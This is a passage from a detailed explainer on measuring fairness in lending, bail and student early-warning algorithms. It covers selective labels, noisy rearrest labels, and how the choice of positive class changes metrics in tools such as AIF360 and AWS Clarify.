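If *W* of the refused applicants in A would have repaid, A's wrong refusal rate is *W*/(720 + *W*). *W* could be anything from 0 to 220, so the rate could be as high as 220/940. For B, the same calculation gives a maximum of 500/980. The lender can't even tell which group is worse off, since B's rate could be 51 points higher than A's or 23 points lower. (The true rates in the example are 10% for A and 20% for B.)

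Refused applicants are probably no more likely to repay than approved ones, but assuming this only lowers the maximum wrong refusal rates for the two groups to 22% and 50%. Comparing the groups is easier than measuring either rate. B has the higher rate unless refused applicants in A are at least 3.4 times as likely to repay as those in B. An auditor who finds such a large difference implausible can conclude that B has the higher rate.

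The lender could also approve some of the refused applicants at random. Suppose it lent to 50 of the 500 in B and 12 repaid. It would then estimate that 120 of the 500 would have repaid, which gives a wrong refusal rate of 20%. The margin of error would be about 11% to 27%, far narrower than the original range, but the lender would have to accept 38 more defaults.

### Testing on approved people, or guessing the rest

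Measuring fairness only among approved people does not avoid the problem. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) proved in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that a gap of zero among them does not guarantee a gap of zero among all applicants. Equal opportunity cannot be tested on this sample because everyone in it was approved, so the approval rate among repayers is 100% in both groups, however many repayers the lender turned away.

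Another option is to predict the missing results and count the predictions as if they were real. Lenders call this reject inference. Valdrighi and colleagues worked out how errors in those predictions affect the measured rates. For equal opportunity, their formula amounts to:

measured approval rate of repayers = true approval rate × (1 − refusal rate × mean signed error among the refused ÷ measured base rate)

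In group B, 24% of refused applicants would have repaid. If the lender's model predicts that only 10% would have, the mean signed error among them is −0.14, and the lender counts 50 wrong refusals instead of 120. The measured wrong refusal rate is then 50/530, or 9.4%. If the model is accurate for group A, whose wrong refusal rate is 10%, B looks slightly better off than A. A model that underpredicts repayment for a group can therefore cause wrong refusals and lead the lender to undercount them.

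Training a system to reduce the measured gap is particularly risky, because the system can exploit prediction errors to shrink that gap while the true gap stays the same. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate the errors by giving more weight to approved people who resemble the refused ones, and encourage the system to approve a wider range of people while it learns. In partly simulated tests, their method performed about as well as a system that could see everyone's outcomes.

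### Four missing numbers in New York

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, estimated an algorithm's errors among all defendants, including those whom judges had detained. A court could hardly release defendants by lottery, so they used differences between judges in New York City, where a rotating schedule largely determines which judge hears a new case and some judges release many more people than others. Their data covered 595,186 cases from 2008 to 2013, heard by 268 judges, who released 73% of the defendants.

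They first trained an algorithm on released defendants to predict pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. It used 38 facts about the case and the defendant's past, but not race. They set its threshold so that it recommended release for 73% of defendants, the same share the judges had released.

The algorithm can score a detained defendant as easily as a released one, so its recommended release rate for each race, *t*, is known. Only four numbers are missing, two for each race:

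- *m*, the share of defendants who would commit misconduct if released
- *k*, the share whom the algorithm would release and who would then commit misconduct

Both error rates follow from these. The wrong approval rate is *k*/*m*. Of the people the algorithm would release, *t* − *k* would do well, out of the 1 − *m* who would do well in total. So:

wrong refusal rate = 1 − (*t* − *k*)/(1 − *m*)

If a judge released everyone and the schedule gave that judge a typical mix of defendants, the misconduct rate among them would be *m*. No New York judge was that lenient, so Arnold and colleagues extrapolated. For each judge and race, they estimated the release rate and the misconduct rate among the people released. They then fitted a curve for each race relating misconduct to release rates, and used its value at a release rate of 100% as their estimate of *m*.

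Among white defendants whom judges released, 26.6% committed misconduct, while the curve reached 34.6%. For Black defendants, the figures were 33.2% and 43.6%. The curve's higher figures make sense if judges tend to detain the riskiest people. The researchers estimated *k* the same way, by plotting the share of each judge's released defendants who both had a release recommendation from the algorithm and then committed misconduct.

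The first two rows below are their estimates. The others are calculated from the published figures.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released (*m*) | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Recommended for release and would commit misconduct (*k*) | 22.6% | 21.3% |
| Recommended for release (*t*) | 78% | 68% |
| Wrong approval rate | 65% | 49% |
| Wrong refusal rate | 15% | 17% |

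### Which errors produced the gap

The algorithm recommended release for white defendants at a rate 8 percentage points higher than for Black defendants with identical misconduct potential. This difference accounted for 77% of the overall gap in its recommendations, according to the abstract of Arnold, Dobbie and Hull's 2020 working paper of the same title. (The body gives 7.9 of 10.4 points, or 76.0%.) The rest of the gap reflects the groups' difference in misconduct potential. A simpler model, based on most of the factors in the Public Safety Assessment, had a similar gap of 6.7 points.

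The 8 points are an average of two gaps, weighted by how many defendants would and would not commit misconduct. Among those who would, the algorithm recommended release about 16 points more often for white defendants. Among those who would not, the difference was about 2.5 points and was not statistically significant. About four-fifths of the measured discrimination therefore arises because the algorithm wrongly recommended release more often for white defendants.

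Measuring only wrong refusals would give no firm evidence of unfairness at this release rate, although the gap becomes significant when the algorithm releases fewer people. Arnold and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer their broader measure. The choice depends on whether detention can wrong someone even when the prediction is correct, a question Long raised. The result is different again when errors are counted as a share of predictions. Among people whom the algorithm would release, about 29% of white defendants and 31% of Black defendants would commit misconduct, so by that test it is slightly lenient towards Black defendants.

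Arnold and colleagues also repeated the measurement using only released defendants, as an auditor without their method would have to. The estimated gap was just 1.2 points smaller, a difference of borderline statistical significance, so selective labels mattered little in this case. They could matter more for a lender that refuses half its applicants, since New York judges released nearly three-quarters of these defendants.

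### How far to trust the extrapolation

The method assumes that judges in the same courthouse and period see comparable defendants. Arnold and colleagues checked whether defendants' characteristics predicted how lenient their judge was, and found no statistically significant relationship overall. The method also assumes that judges affect misconduct only by releasing or detaining people. This would be false if, for example, a high bail payment made a released defendant behave more carefully. Nobody can test this second assumption fully, but it is fairly plausible because bail judges make only the bail decision in a case.

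The method's main weakness is the last stretch of the curve, where there are few or no judges. A straight line, a quadratic curve and a more flexible curve gave gaps of 8.6, 8.0 and 7.9 points, so the choice of curve made little difference. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022), a companion study of the judges' own decisions, tested the extrapolation on predicted misconduct, which can be calculated for detained defendants too. The curves came close to the true averages for both races. The method does not assume, as many studies of this kind do, that judges agree on which defendants are riskiest.

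Without extrapolation, the companion study's records only narrow misconduct potential to between 20.4% and 43.7% for white defendants and between 23.1% and 53.6% for Black defendants. By the arithmetic used for the lender, the judges' own wrong refusal rates could then be anywhere from 0% to 29% for white defendants and from 0% to 40% for Black defendants. The extrapolated estimates imply rates of about 14% and 18%.

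Lenient judges narrow these ranges. If a judge releases 90% of defendants and 30% of those released commit misconduct, the rate for all defendants must be between 27% and 37%, because only a tenth of the results are missing. Using judges with a release rate of 80%, Arnold and colleagues put the average racial gap in judges' decisions between 2 and 9 percentage points. With a release rate of 90%, the range was 4 to 7 points. Their best estimate was 4.2 points, or 62% of the overall gap in release rates. The evidence that a gap exists is much stronger than the evidence for its exact size, because the gap would disappear only if Black defendants' misconduct potential were 17 points higher than white defendants', nearly twice the difference they estimated.

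### Building a corrected algorithm

In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) later used the same variation between judges to correct a risk score. They studied linear scores, which multiply each fact about a defendant by a weight and add the results. Suppose each prior conviction adds 3 points of risk, and Black defendants have on average 0.5 more convictions than white defendants with the same misconduct potential, perhaps because of biased policing. Convictions then add 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 undeserved points to the average Black defendant's score. The total racial gap in scores at equal misconduct potential is the sum of such products over all the facts in the score.

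Their correction estimates the racial difference in each fact among people with equal misconduct potential, subtracts it from Black defendants' values, and fits a new score to the adjusted facts. Misconduct potential is unknown for detained people, so the researchers estimated the necessary averages and correlations by extrapolating across judges. In the 2024 version of the paper, a conventional model gave Black defendants scores 2.5 percentage points (8%) higher than those of white defendants with the same misconduct potential. The correction removed this gap and reduced the mean squared error by 12.1%.

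Arnold and colleagues call this a rare "free lunch", but the gains in accuracy and fairness came from different steps. Correcting for selective labels alone cut the error by about 12.5% and barely changed the racial gap. Removing the gap then made the predictions slightly less accurate, so a court that had already corrected for selection would face a small tradeoff between accuracy and fairness.

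The corrected score also balances the groups only on average across defendants who would do well and those who would not. A gap among those who would do well could remain if an opposite gap among the others offset it, so a team concerned about wrong refusals would still have to check the defendants who would do well separately. The correction uses race explicitly, which could expose a court to a claim of disparate treatment, and Arnold and colleagues say its legal status is unclear.

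### Choosing between equally accurate models

A lender may not need a correction if it can find another model that is just as accurate and has a smaller gap. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) presents a way to search for one. The user sets a limit on average error, usually close to the existing model's error, and the method searches for the model with the smallest gap between groups within that limit. The gap can be measured in average scores across everyone or only among people with the same outcome. A lender worried about wrong refusals would measure it among people who repay.

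To handle selective labels, they assume that the recorded facts about an applicant include everything that affects both the lending decision and repayment. They also assume that every type of applicant has some chance of getting a loan. A lender can then train a model on funded loans and use it to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid. The first assumption would fail if loan officers refused people because of something said in a phone call and never recorded. The New York method does not need this assumption, but it needs something like random assignment, which few banks have.

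Coston and colleagues tested their method on 7,414 applications for personal loans at Commonwealth Bank of Australia, comparing applicants from disadvantaged regions with the rest. The bank had funded 44.9% of the applications, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. Filling in the missing outcomes of unfunded applicants let them reduce the gap between the two groups without losing much accuracy. Models looked fairer on funded applicants than on all applicants, and some also looked more accurate than they were.

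The experiment shows why a bank should test a model on all its applicants, but it doesn't show how well the method estimates the rate of wrong refusals. To provide known right answers, the experiment used funding decisions and defaults simulated from the recorded facts, which made the method's main assumption true by construction. The gap it measured was also in average predicted risk, which a bank can calculate for every applicant without knowing who repaid.

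They also looked for alternatives to COMPAS that used only age and prior offenses. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS's average predictions were 0.174 higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, on a scale from 0 to 1. Models with nearly the same accuracy had gaps between 0.044 and 0.117. A court could therefore have used a model with a much smaller gap and almost no loss of accuracy, though none of these models eliminated the gap. The data left out people who had stayed in jail, and this analysis did not correct for that.

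Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, give a test that can sometimes prove a better rule exists without assuming anything about the missing results. When an existing algorithm fails the test, they construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the refused people would have done. For example, if a recognizable set of approved borrowers mostly defaulted, refusing similar applicants would certainly reduce mistakes. The result covers only fairness defined as equal approval rates, which an auditor can check without knowing who repaid. For measures that depend on the missing results, such as the wrong refusal rate, they still have to assume that the recorded facts explain who was selected.

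### When the recorded result is wrong

Even complete records can mislead if they do not measure what matters, as when arrests are used to measure crime. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, calculated how much a fairness measure could change if police miss more reoffending in one group than in another.

They call people who reoffended without being arrested "hidden recidivists". To keep the calculation simple, they assume that nobody was arrested for an offense they did not commit, and that only white defendants include hidden recidivists. The second assumption represents the additional share of white defendants' offenses that police miss. Each hidden recidivist moves from the group who did well to the group who did badly. This changes a wrong refusal to a right one if the tool had rated the person high risk, and a right approval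 to a wrong one if it had rated them low risk.

In the COMPAS data, the recorded rearrest rate was about 12 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. Suppose white defendants had actually reoffended at the rate recorded for Black defendants, so that about 294 of the 2,454 white defendants reoffended without it being recorded. The last column gives the possible values for white defendants in that case, using the formulas from Fogliato and colleagues.

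| | Black, as recorded | White, as recorded | White, with 294 hidden recidivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusal rate | 45% | 23% | 5% to 29% |
| Wrong approval rate | 28% | 48% | 37% to 60% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% | 59% to 94% |

The gap in wrong refusal rates could shrink from 21 points to about 16 or grow to about 40. It would shrink only if COMPAS had rated fewer than 23% of the hidden recidivists as higher-risk, which is the rate for white defendants with no rearrest. The gap in wrong approval rates would shrink only if COMPAS had rated more than 52% of the hidden recidivists as higher-risk, which is the rate for white defendants whom police did rearrest. If the share were between 23% and 52%, which seems the most natural guess, both gaps would be wider than the recorded ones.

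This weakens a common defence of COMPAS, that its error rates differ only because one group reoffends more. Even if both groups had reoffended equally often, Black defendants who did not reoffend would still have been much more likely to be rated higher risk.

The comparison that favoured COMPAS, in the last row of the table, is less robust. Only about 33 hidden recidivists among the white defendants rated higher risk would equalize the two groups' figures, and any more would reverse the order. Calibration tests can be just as sensitive. Fogliato and colleagues found that COMPAS passed one such test across its ten score levels, but that 20 hidden recidivists would be enough to make it fail if all of them had a score of 8. That is an extreme case, and the number rose to 30 when they required the hidden cases to be more spread out.

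Undetected offending can also make a tool appear to overpredict risk when it doesn't. A risk tool built from Pennsylvania sentencing records appeared to overpredict white offenders' risk. If police had missed 6.9% of white reoffenders, the tool could have been calibrated for actual offending. If police had missed many more, it could have been underpredicting white offenders' risk, and lowering their scores to correct the apparent overprediction would have made the underprediction worse.

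These calculations describe what could be true and do not measure how much offending police miss. Fogliato and colleagues note that limited evidence suggests the chance of arrest differs little by race for violent crimes, and more for minor offenses. A fairness measure based on rearrests for violent crimes is therefore probably safer than one based on any rearrest, though it will have fewer cases.

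The New York estimates have this weakness in addition to selective labels. About half of the recorded misconduct there was a new arrest with no missed court date, so unequal policing could affect the estimates of misconduct potential. New York law requires judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court, which depends less on the police. Arnold and colleagues reported that their main finding about judges also held under other definitions of misconduct.

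## How the choice of favourable outcome changes the measure

One fairness measure can turn into another in two ways. A programmer can swap which result the software codes as 1, which renames the errors but changes no decisions, so the team only has to relabel its results. An institution can also put the same prediction to a different use, such as offering people help instead of detaining them. Different errors then cause the harm, and the team has to decide again which ones matter.

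### What renaming changes

Suppose the lender in the worked example codes default as 1 instead of repayment, but still approves and refuses the same people. The table shows what the standard formulas give under each coding.

| Measure | Repayment coded 1: A / B | Default coded 1: A / B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86% / 86% | 86% / 86% |
| Equalized odds difference | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share predicted positive | 78% / 50% | 22% / 50% |
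| Equal opportunity (true positive rate) | 90% / 80% | 70% / 95% |
| Predictive parity (share of positive predictions that are correct) | 92.3% / 96.0% | 63.6% / 76.0% |
| Treatment equality (false negatives per false positive) | 1.33 / 6.00 | 0.75 / 0.17 |

Accuracy and equalized odds don't change when the positive outcome switches from repayment to default, because accuracy counts every correct decision and equalized odds compares both error rates, which only swap names. Calibration doesn't change either, since a 70% chance of repaying is the same forecast as a 30% chance of defaulting. The gap in positive prediction rates is still 28 percentage points, but its sign flips because a positive prediction now means a refusal instead of an approval.

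Equal opportunity changes with the coding. Under the first coding, it compares repayers' chances of approval, and B's rate is 10 points lower. Under the second, it compares defaulters' chances of refusal, and A's rate is 25 points lower. Someone who reads a lower rate as a disadvantage would conclude that B is disadvantaged under the first coding and A under the second. Predictive parity also changes, from comparing the share of approved applicants who repay to comparing the share of refused applicants who would default, and the gap grows from 3.7 points to 12.4.

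A lender that meets treatment equality exactly still meets it when the coding is switched, because equal ratios stay equal when inverted. If the ratios differ, the size of the difference depends on the coding, and here it is 4.67 under one and 0.58 under the other.

The benefit score from Speicher and colleagues also depends on the coding. It normally gives 2 to a wrongly approved applicant and 0 to a wrongly refused one, but these values swap when default is coded as 1. The inequality index for the lender's 2,000 applicants then falls from 0.077 to 0.061, although no decision has changed. Amazon offers this index in its cloud software, and AWS's *Generalized entropy (GE)* treats a false positive as a benefit, which makes sense only if the person would want the positive prediction.

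### Ratios of approvals and ratios of refusals

Ratios can mislead even when everyone agrees on which outcome is favourable. Suppose a lender approves 95% of one group and 98% of another. The ratio of approval rates is 0.97, which passes the 80% rule. But the lender refuses 5% of the first group and 2% of the second, so members of the first group are 2.5 times as likely to be refused. The difference between the groups is 3 percentage points whether it is calculated from approvals or refusals.

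A lender that approves nearly everyone can hardly fail a test based on the ratio of approval rates. If the test requires a ratio of at least 80% and the lender approves 98% of one group, it can pass by approving 78.4% of the other, even though it then refuses members of that group almost 11 times as often.

The reverse happens when an institution selects hardly anyone. The city project described earlier offered preventive help to 150 of about 400,000 people. Saleiro and colleagues report that 0.055% of African Americans and 0.028% of white people were selected, a ratio of about 2. The shares not selected were 99.945% and 99.972%, a ratio of almost exactly 1.

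The lender in the worked example wrongly refuses 20% of B's repayers and 10% of A's, a ratio of 2, which is far outside the band of 0.8 to 1.25 that Saleiro and colleagues use as an example. It approves 80% of B's repayers and 90% of A's, a ratio of 0.89, which is within the band. An auditor could therefore fail or pass the same lender depending on whether they compare refusals or approvals. The difference between the groups' rates is 10 points either way, but a gap of, say, 3 points may be trivial or serious depending on how rare the outcome is. If the auditor publishes both groups' rates, readers can work out whichever comparison they need.

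### Mix-ups in papers and software

Some fairness definitions depend on which result is desirable, while others depend only on which result is labelled positive. Berk and colleagues code failure on parole as positive because failure is the reason for doing the assessment, though they call the choice arbitrary. They point out that equal opportunity applies to the more desirable result, which here is success on parole. Chouldechova's predictive parity applies to whichever result is labelled positive, even if it is undesirable. So when a bail tool codes reoffending as 1, equal opportunity requires equal *false positive* rates. A programmer who remembers it as "equal true positive rates" will compare defendants who reoffended instead of those who did not.

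Sometimes neither outcome is clearly better. Berk and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested for burglary or for buying a gun on another person's behalf (a straw purchase). It is hard to say what equal opportunity would mean for this model.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, call a decision positive when it benefits the person affected. If COMPAS wrongly predicts that a defendant will reoffend, they count that as a false negative, while ProPublica counted it as a false positive. Both usages are legitimate, but a reader who assumes the wrong one can take an argument to mean its opposite. For example, Cofone and Strandburg write that the public would know something was badly wrong with criminal justice if false negatives outweighed false positives. They mean courts wrongly punishing more people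 than they wrongly let go. In the usual terms, the same words would mean courts wrongly letting go more people than they wrongly punish, which is the balance Cofone and Strandburg defend when they cite the maxim that it is better to free ten guilty people than to punish one innocent one.

The paper also breaks its own convention when it says that PredPol, a program that tells police where to expect crime, has 99.4% to 99.9% false positives. Here "false positives" means wrong flags, which are false negatives by the paper's definition. The inconsistency would matter in practice because the paper proposes that lopsided errors should create a legal presumption that a system's owner must disclose more about it. A court applying that presumption would have to know which convention an error table followed.

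IBM's AIF360 toolkit defines errors by the favourable label instead of by the number 1. In AIF360, a false negative is someone whose true label is favourable but whose predicted label is unfavourable. In the COMPAS data, that is a person who was predicted to reoffend but did not, so ProPublica's false positives are false negatives in AIF360.

AIF360's equal opportunity measure is correct only if the user sets the favourable label correctly. It subtracts the privileged group's true positive rate from the other group's. With ProPublica's counts and the correct setting, the result for Black defendants compared with white defendants is about −0.21, because COMPAS gave low-risk ratings to 55% of the Black defendants and 77% of the white defendants who were not rearrested. If the user leaves the setting at its default of 1, the result is about +0.20, because the formula instead compares the shares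 of rearrested defendants who had higher-risk ratings, which were 72% and 52%. This wrong result suggests that COMPAS favoured Black defendants, and it is easy to miss because it is about the same size as the correct one.

Another AIF360 loader for the same data labels people with the words "Survived" or "Recidivated", which are much harder to misread than 0 and 1.

Amazon has published two formulas for treatment equality. The current one, in AWS's *Treatment Equality (TE)*, part of the documentation for Clarify, subtracts the ratio of false negatives to false positives in group a from the same ratio in group d. In Amazon's example, a lender wrongly refuses 8 of 100 applicants from a and wrongly approves 6, and it wrongly refuses 5 of 50 applicants from d and wrongly approves 2. The result is 5/2 − 8/6, or about 1.17.

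An earlier version of the documentation inverted both ratios and subtracted in the other order, which gives 6/8 − 2/5 = 0.35. AWS accepts either version. In both, a positive number means that wrong refusals make up a larger part of d's errors than of a's. If the lender codes default as 1, the current formula gives −0.35 and the earlier one −1.17, so the measure can take four different values for the same 150 applicants.

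The current formula is also more sensitive to small counts than the earlier one. If the lender had made one wrong approval in d instead of two, the current formula's value would rise from 1.17 to 3.67, while the earlier one's would rise from 0.35 to 0.55. The current formula is therefore a poor choice for a cautious lender, who makes few wrong approvals.

### When the prediction has a different use

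Labelling outcomes consistently does not determine which mistakes do harm. AWS's *Specificity difference (SD)* compares the share of defaulters the lender correctly refuses in each group. It counts a higher rate for group d than for group a as bias against d, which assumes that a wrong approval benefits the borrower. This is true of only some loans.

In other settings the answer can reverse. Suppose one court detains everyone with a COMPAS score above 4, and another offers the same people a place in a support programme. The table uses ProPublica's figures for both and leaves out any effect of detention or support on rearrests.

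| Use of the score | Harmful mistake | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detention | Flagged, as a share of people not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| Detention | Not rearrested, as a share of people flagged | 37% | 41% |
| Support | Missed, as a share of people rearrested | 28% | 48% |
| Support | Rearrested, as a share of people not flagged | 35% | 29% |

The detention court harms people it flags needlessly, and the support court harms people it fails to flag. If each court divides the number of people harmed by the number who actually had the relevant outcome, Black defendants are worse off under detention and white defendants are worse off under support. If each divides by the number who received the relevant prediction instead, both conclusions reverse.

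Saleiro and colleagues designed a "fairness tree" to help with this choice after data scientists and policymakers who tried their toolkit, Aequitas, complained that it offered many measures but no guidance. Users of the tree say whether they will act on the predictions, and whether the action will hurt the people it affects (a punitive use, such as a housing inspection that could lead to fines) or help them (an assistive use, such as housing assistance).

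"Positive" here means that the institution takes action. For punitive uses, Saleiro and colleagues recommend comparing false positives, as already described for bail. For assistive uses, they recommend comparing false negatives, either as a share of the people left out or as a share of those who needed help. In both cases, the people counted are those who should have had the favourable outcome but did not get it.

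The names can still confuse people. Oracle's *Fairness Metrics*, a guide to a similar toolkit, classifies a model that picks candidates for job interviews as assistive and one that identifies high-risk loan applicants as punitive, though many people would call lending a form of help. If the team applies either description consistently, it will measure the share of repayers who are wrongly refused a loan. This share is the false positive rate of a model that looks for defaulters and the false negative rate of a model that looks for repayers.

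A team that treats lending as assistive makes a mistake if it uses the false negative rate of a model that predicts default. That rate is the share of defaulters who are wrongly approved. In the worked example it is 30% in A and 5% in B, so the team would conclude that A was worse off, even though the lender was rejecting B's repayers at twice the rate of A's.

Oracle also lists equal approval rates as suitable only for punitive uses. This is hard to justify, because the approval gap is the same size whether or not the use is described as punitive.

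### Mixed uses, scarce places and disagreement

Some uses are neither clearly punitive nor clearly assistive. Saleiro and colleagues examined a police department's system for predicting which officers would have a harmful encounter with the public. Flagged officers could get training or counselling, which might help them, but being flagged could plausibly also damage their careers. The researchers therefore compared groups on two kinds of mistake, flagging officers wrongly and failing to flag officers who should have been flagged. Divorced and African American officers had worse results on both. Female officers and officers of unknown race had slightly worse results only on the second, measured as the share of unflagged officers who went on to have a harmful encounter. Which groups needed attention therefore depended partly on whether a flag was good or bad for an officer.

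Their rule also mixes two different reasons for worrying about false positives. It recommends measuring them if the action could hurt people or is very expensive. An expensive support programme meets the second condition but is also assistive, so the rule gives conflicting recommendations. The expense is a good reason for the institution to avoid wasting places, but it does not mean that a wasted place harms the person who got it.

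Choosing a measure is harder when only a few people can be selected. In the city project, about 4.4% of the 400,000 people, or 17,600, went on to reoffend. The list of 150 contained about 110 of them. Any list that short would miss more than 99% of the people at risk, so Saleiro and colleagues considered the false negative rate inappropriate. They instead compared the share of people left off the list who went on to reoffend, which was 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for white people. They treated this ratio of 1.6 as a sign of bias.

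With so few places, though, that figure can hardly differ from a group's overall rate of reoffending. The data included roughly 90,000 African Americans, who received about 50 of the 150 places. The city would have needed about 2,000 well-chosen places for African Americans alone to lower their figure from 5.6% to 3.5%. Since no list of 150 could have closed the gap, the gap reflects recorded reoffending more than it reflects the model.

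A better measure for a small programme is the share of people in need who get a place. If the list was equally accurate for both groups, it reached about 0.7% of the African Americans who would have reoffended and 0.6% of the white people. This is simply 100% minus the false negative rate, yet the ratio is about 1.2 and now slightly favours African Americans. (The list had only about 15 white people on it, so the difference could easily be chance.)

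The tree also assumes that everyone agrees on whether the action helps. In child welfare, a parent who has done nothing wrong wants no investigation, while a child who is being abused needs one. Cofone and Strandburg suggest that agencies have more data on poor families and therefore wrongly predict abuse more often among them, while missing more abuse in better-off families. A team that considered only the parents' interests would call the system unfair to poor families, while one that considered only the children's might call it unfair to children in richer families. Both could be right, so labelling one outcome as favourable would hide one of these two problems.

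### An early-warning system for students

Colleges use early-warning systems to predict which students will not finish, so that advisors can contact them. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six ways of correcting such a system's predictions after they are made. They could not run the corrections on the commercial system used by their partner, a public college in Ontario, so they built a similar model from the college's records of 168,550 students and tested the corrections on 42,138 of them.

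The model predicted at enrolment whether a student would complete the programme in the time allowed. "Predicted successful" was the positive class, and the advisors' list did not include these students. A false positive was therefore a student who would not finish in time and whom no advisor would contact.

Before any correction, the model flagged 24% of domestic students and 8% of international students. Some of this gap is expected, since the published rates imply that about 66% of domestic students and 84% of international students finished. But the model also missed 56% of the international students who would not finish, compared with 44% of the domestic students who would not. It wrongly flagged 8% of the domestic students who would finish, compared with 2% of the international students who would. These errors therefore hurt international students more if a flag brought help, and domestic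 students more if it mainly brought stigma.

Two of the corrections require a designated disadvantaged group, and as implemented, both presumed it was the smallest group, international students. The first, reject option, changes only borderline cases, where the predicted chance of success is between 40% and 60%. Within that range, it gives the favourable prediction to everyone in the disadvantaged group and the unfavourable prediction to everyone else. The second, bias mitigation, changes predictions that seem to depend on a student's group.

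| | Domestic: flagged | Domestic: missed | International: flagged | International: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 24% | 44% | 8% | 56% |
| Reject option, favouring international students | 29% | 38% | 8% | 58% |
| Reject option, favouring domestic students | 21% | 50% | 12% | 46% |
| Bias mitigation, favouring international students | 24% | 44% | 4% | 77% |

("Missed" is the share of students who would not finish and whom the model left off the list.)

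Bias mitigation, which was meant to favour international students, removed 706 of them from the advisors' list. The published rates imply that about 580 of those students did not finish.

McConvey and colleagues describe these corrections as misdirected, because international students already had the higher rate of favourable predictions. They reran both methods with domestic students, who had the lower rate, as the disadvantaged group. Bias mitigation then changed nothing. Reject option narrowed the gap in predicted success from 16 points to about 9, but it missed more of the domestic students it was supposed to favour.

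They changed the disadvantaged group and kept the positive class the same. For reject option, changing the positive class instead would have had the same effect. If a place on the list is the favourable outcome, a correction that favours international students puts borderline international students on the list and takes borderline domestic students off, which are the same changes as in the third row of the table. So it is equally accurate to say that the method picked the wrong group the first time, or that it picked a reasonable group and moved its members in the wrong direction.

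A third correction shows the risk of applying equal opportunity without checking which outcome is coded as positive. It required successful women and successful men to have nearly the same chance of a correct prediction, and both rates rose above 99%. But among students who would not finish, the share the model missed rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men. McConvey and colleagues call such a result "fairness theatre", because the measure improves while more struggling students go unnoticed. If the college had coded dropping out as 1, equal opportunity would have compared the shares of struggling women and men whom the model missed.

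The figures come from a simulation at one college, and a commercial system could make different errors. It is also uncertain how much the list helps, since McConvey and colleagues cite limited evidence that the support such systems trigger reduces dropout. The point about direction follows from how reject option works, so it does not depend on the figures.

### A procedure for choosing the measure

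A team can avoid most of these mistakes by leaving the words "positive" and "negative" until late in the process.

1. Describe the decision in words and say which outcome the affected person wants. If people disagree, write down each view and carry them all through the next steps.
2. Say who ought to get that outcome. For bail and loans, it is people who would have the good result. For support, it is people who would otherwise have the bad one.
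3. Describe each mistake in a sentence and decide how much harm it does.
4. Choose what to divide by. To find a deserving person's chance of missing out, divide by everyone who ought to get the outcome. To find out how far to trust a refusal, divide by everyone refused. If places are scarce, compare the shares of deserving people who get one.
5. Translate the measure into the software's terms. Then test it on four invented people, one for each combination of decision and result, and check that the wrongly refused person lands in the intended count.
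6. Report both mistakes for each group, with the number of people as well as the rates.
7. Before adopting a correction, count how many people it moves, and in which direction.

The table works through the choices for three decisions.

| | Bail | Loan | Support for students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable outcome | Release | Approval | A place on the advisors' list |
| Who ought to get it | Defendants who would come to court and avoid arrest | Applicants who would repay | Students who would not finish without help |
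| Mistake to measure first | Detaining one of them | Refusing one of them | Missing one of them |
| Its rate, if the bad result is coded 1 | False positive rate | False positive rate | False negative rate |
| Its rate, if the good result is coded 1 | False negative rate | False negative rate | False positive rate |
| Other mistake to report | Releasing someone who offends or misses court | Lending to someone who defaults | Flagging someone who would have managed |
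| What the records lack | Results for detained people | Results for refused people | How helped students would have done without help |

The COMPAS data code rearrest as 1, so a false positive is a defendant who was flagged as high risk but not rearrested. A court using these data for bail would start with the false positive rates, which are 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, and report the false negative rates beside them. To check whether judges could rely equally on a high score for either group, it would divide each group's false positives by the number of people flagged in that group.

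The lender in the worked example would report that it refuses 10% of A's repayers and 20% of B's. These are false positive rates because default is coded 1, even if the bank thinks of its loans as help. It should also report that it approves 30% of A's defaulters and 5% of B's, though a real bank could only estimate all four figures.

If the list is used to offer support, the college would first ask students whether they want to be on it. If most see it as help, the main concern is the struggling students whom the model misses, who make up 56% of struggling international students and 44% of struggling domestic students. The version of reject option that favours domestic students narrows this gap, but partly by taking domestic students off the list. The college could apply only the part that adds borderline international students. In the test data, this would add about 620 students to a list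 of roughly 7,400, and the published rates imply that around 280 of them would not have finished. The model would then miss 46% of struggling international students, and no domestic student would lose a place.
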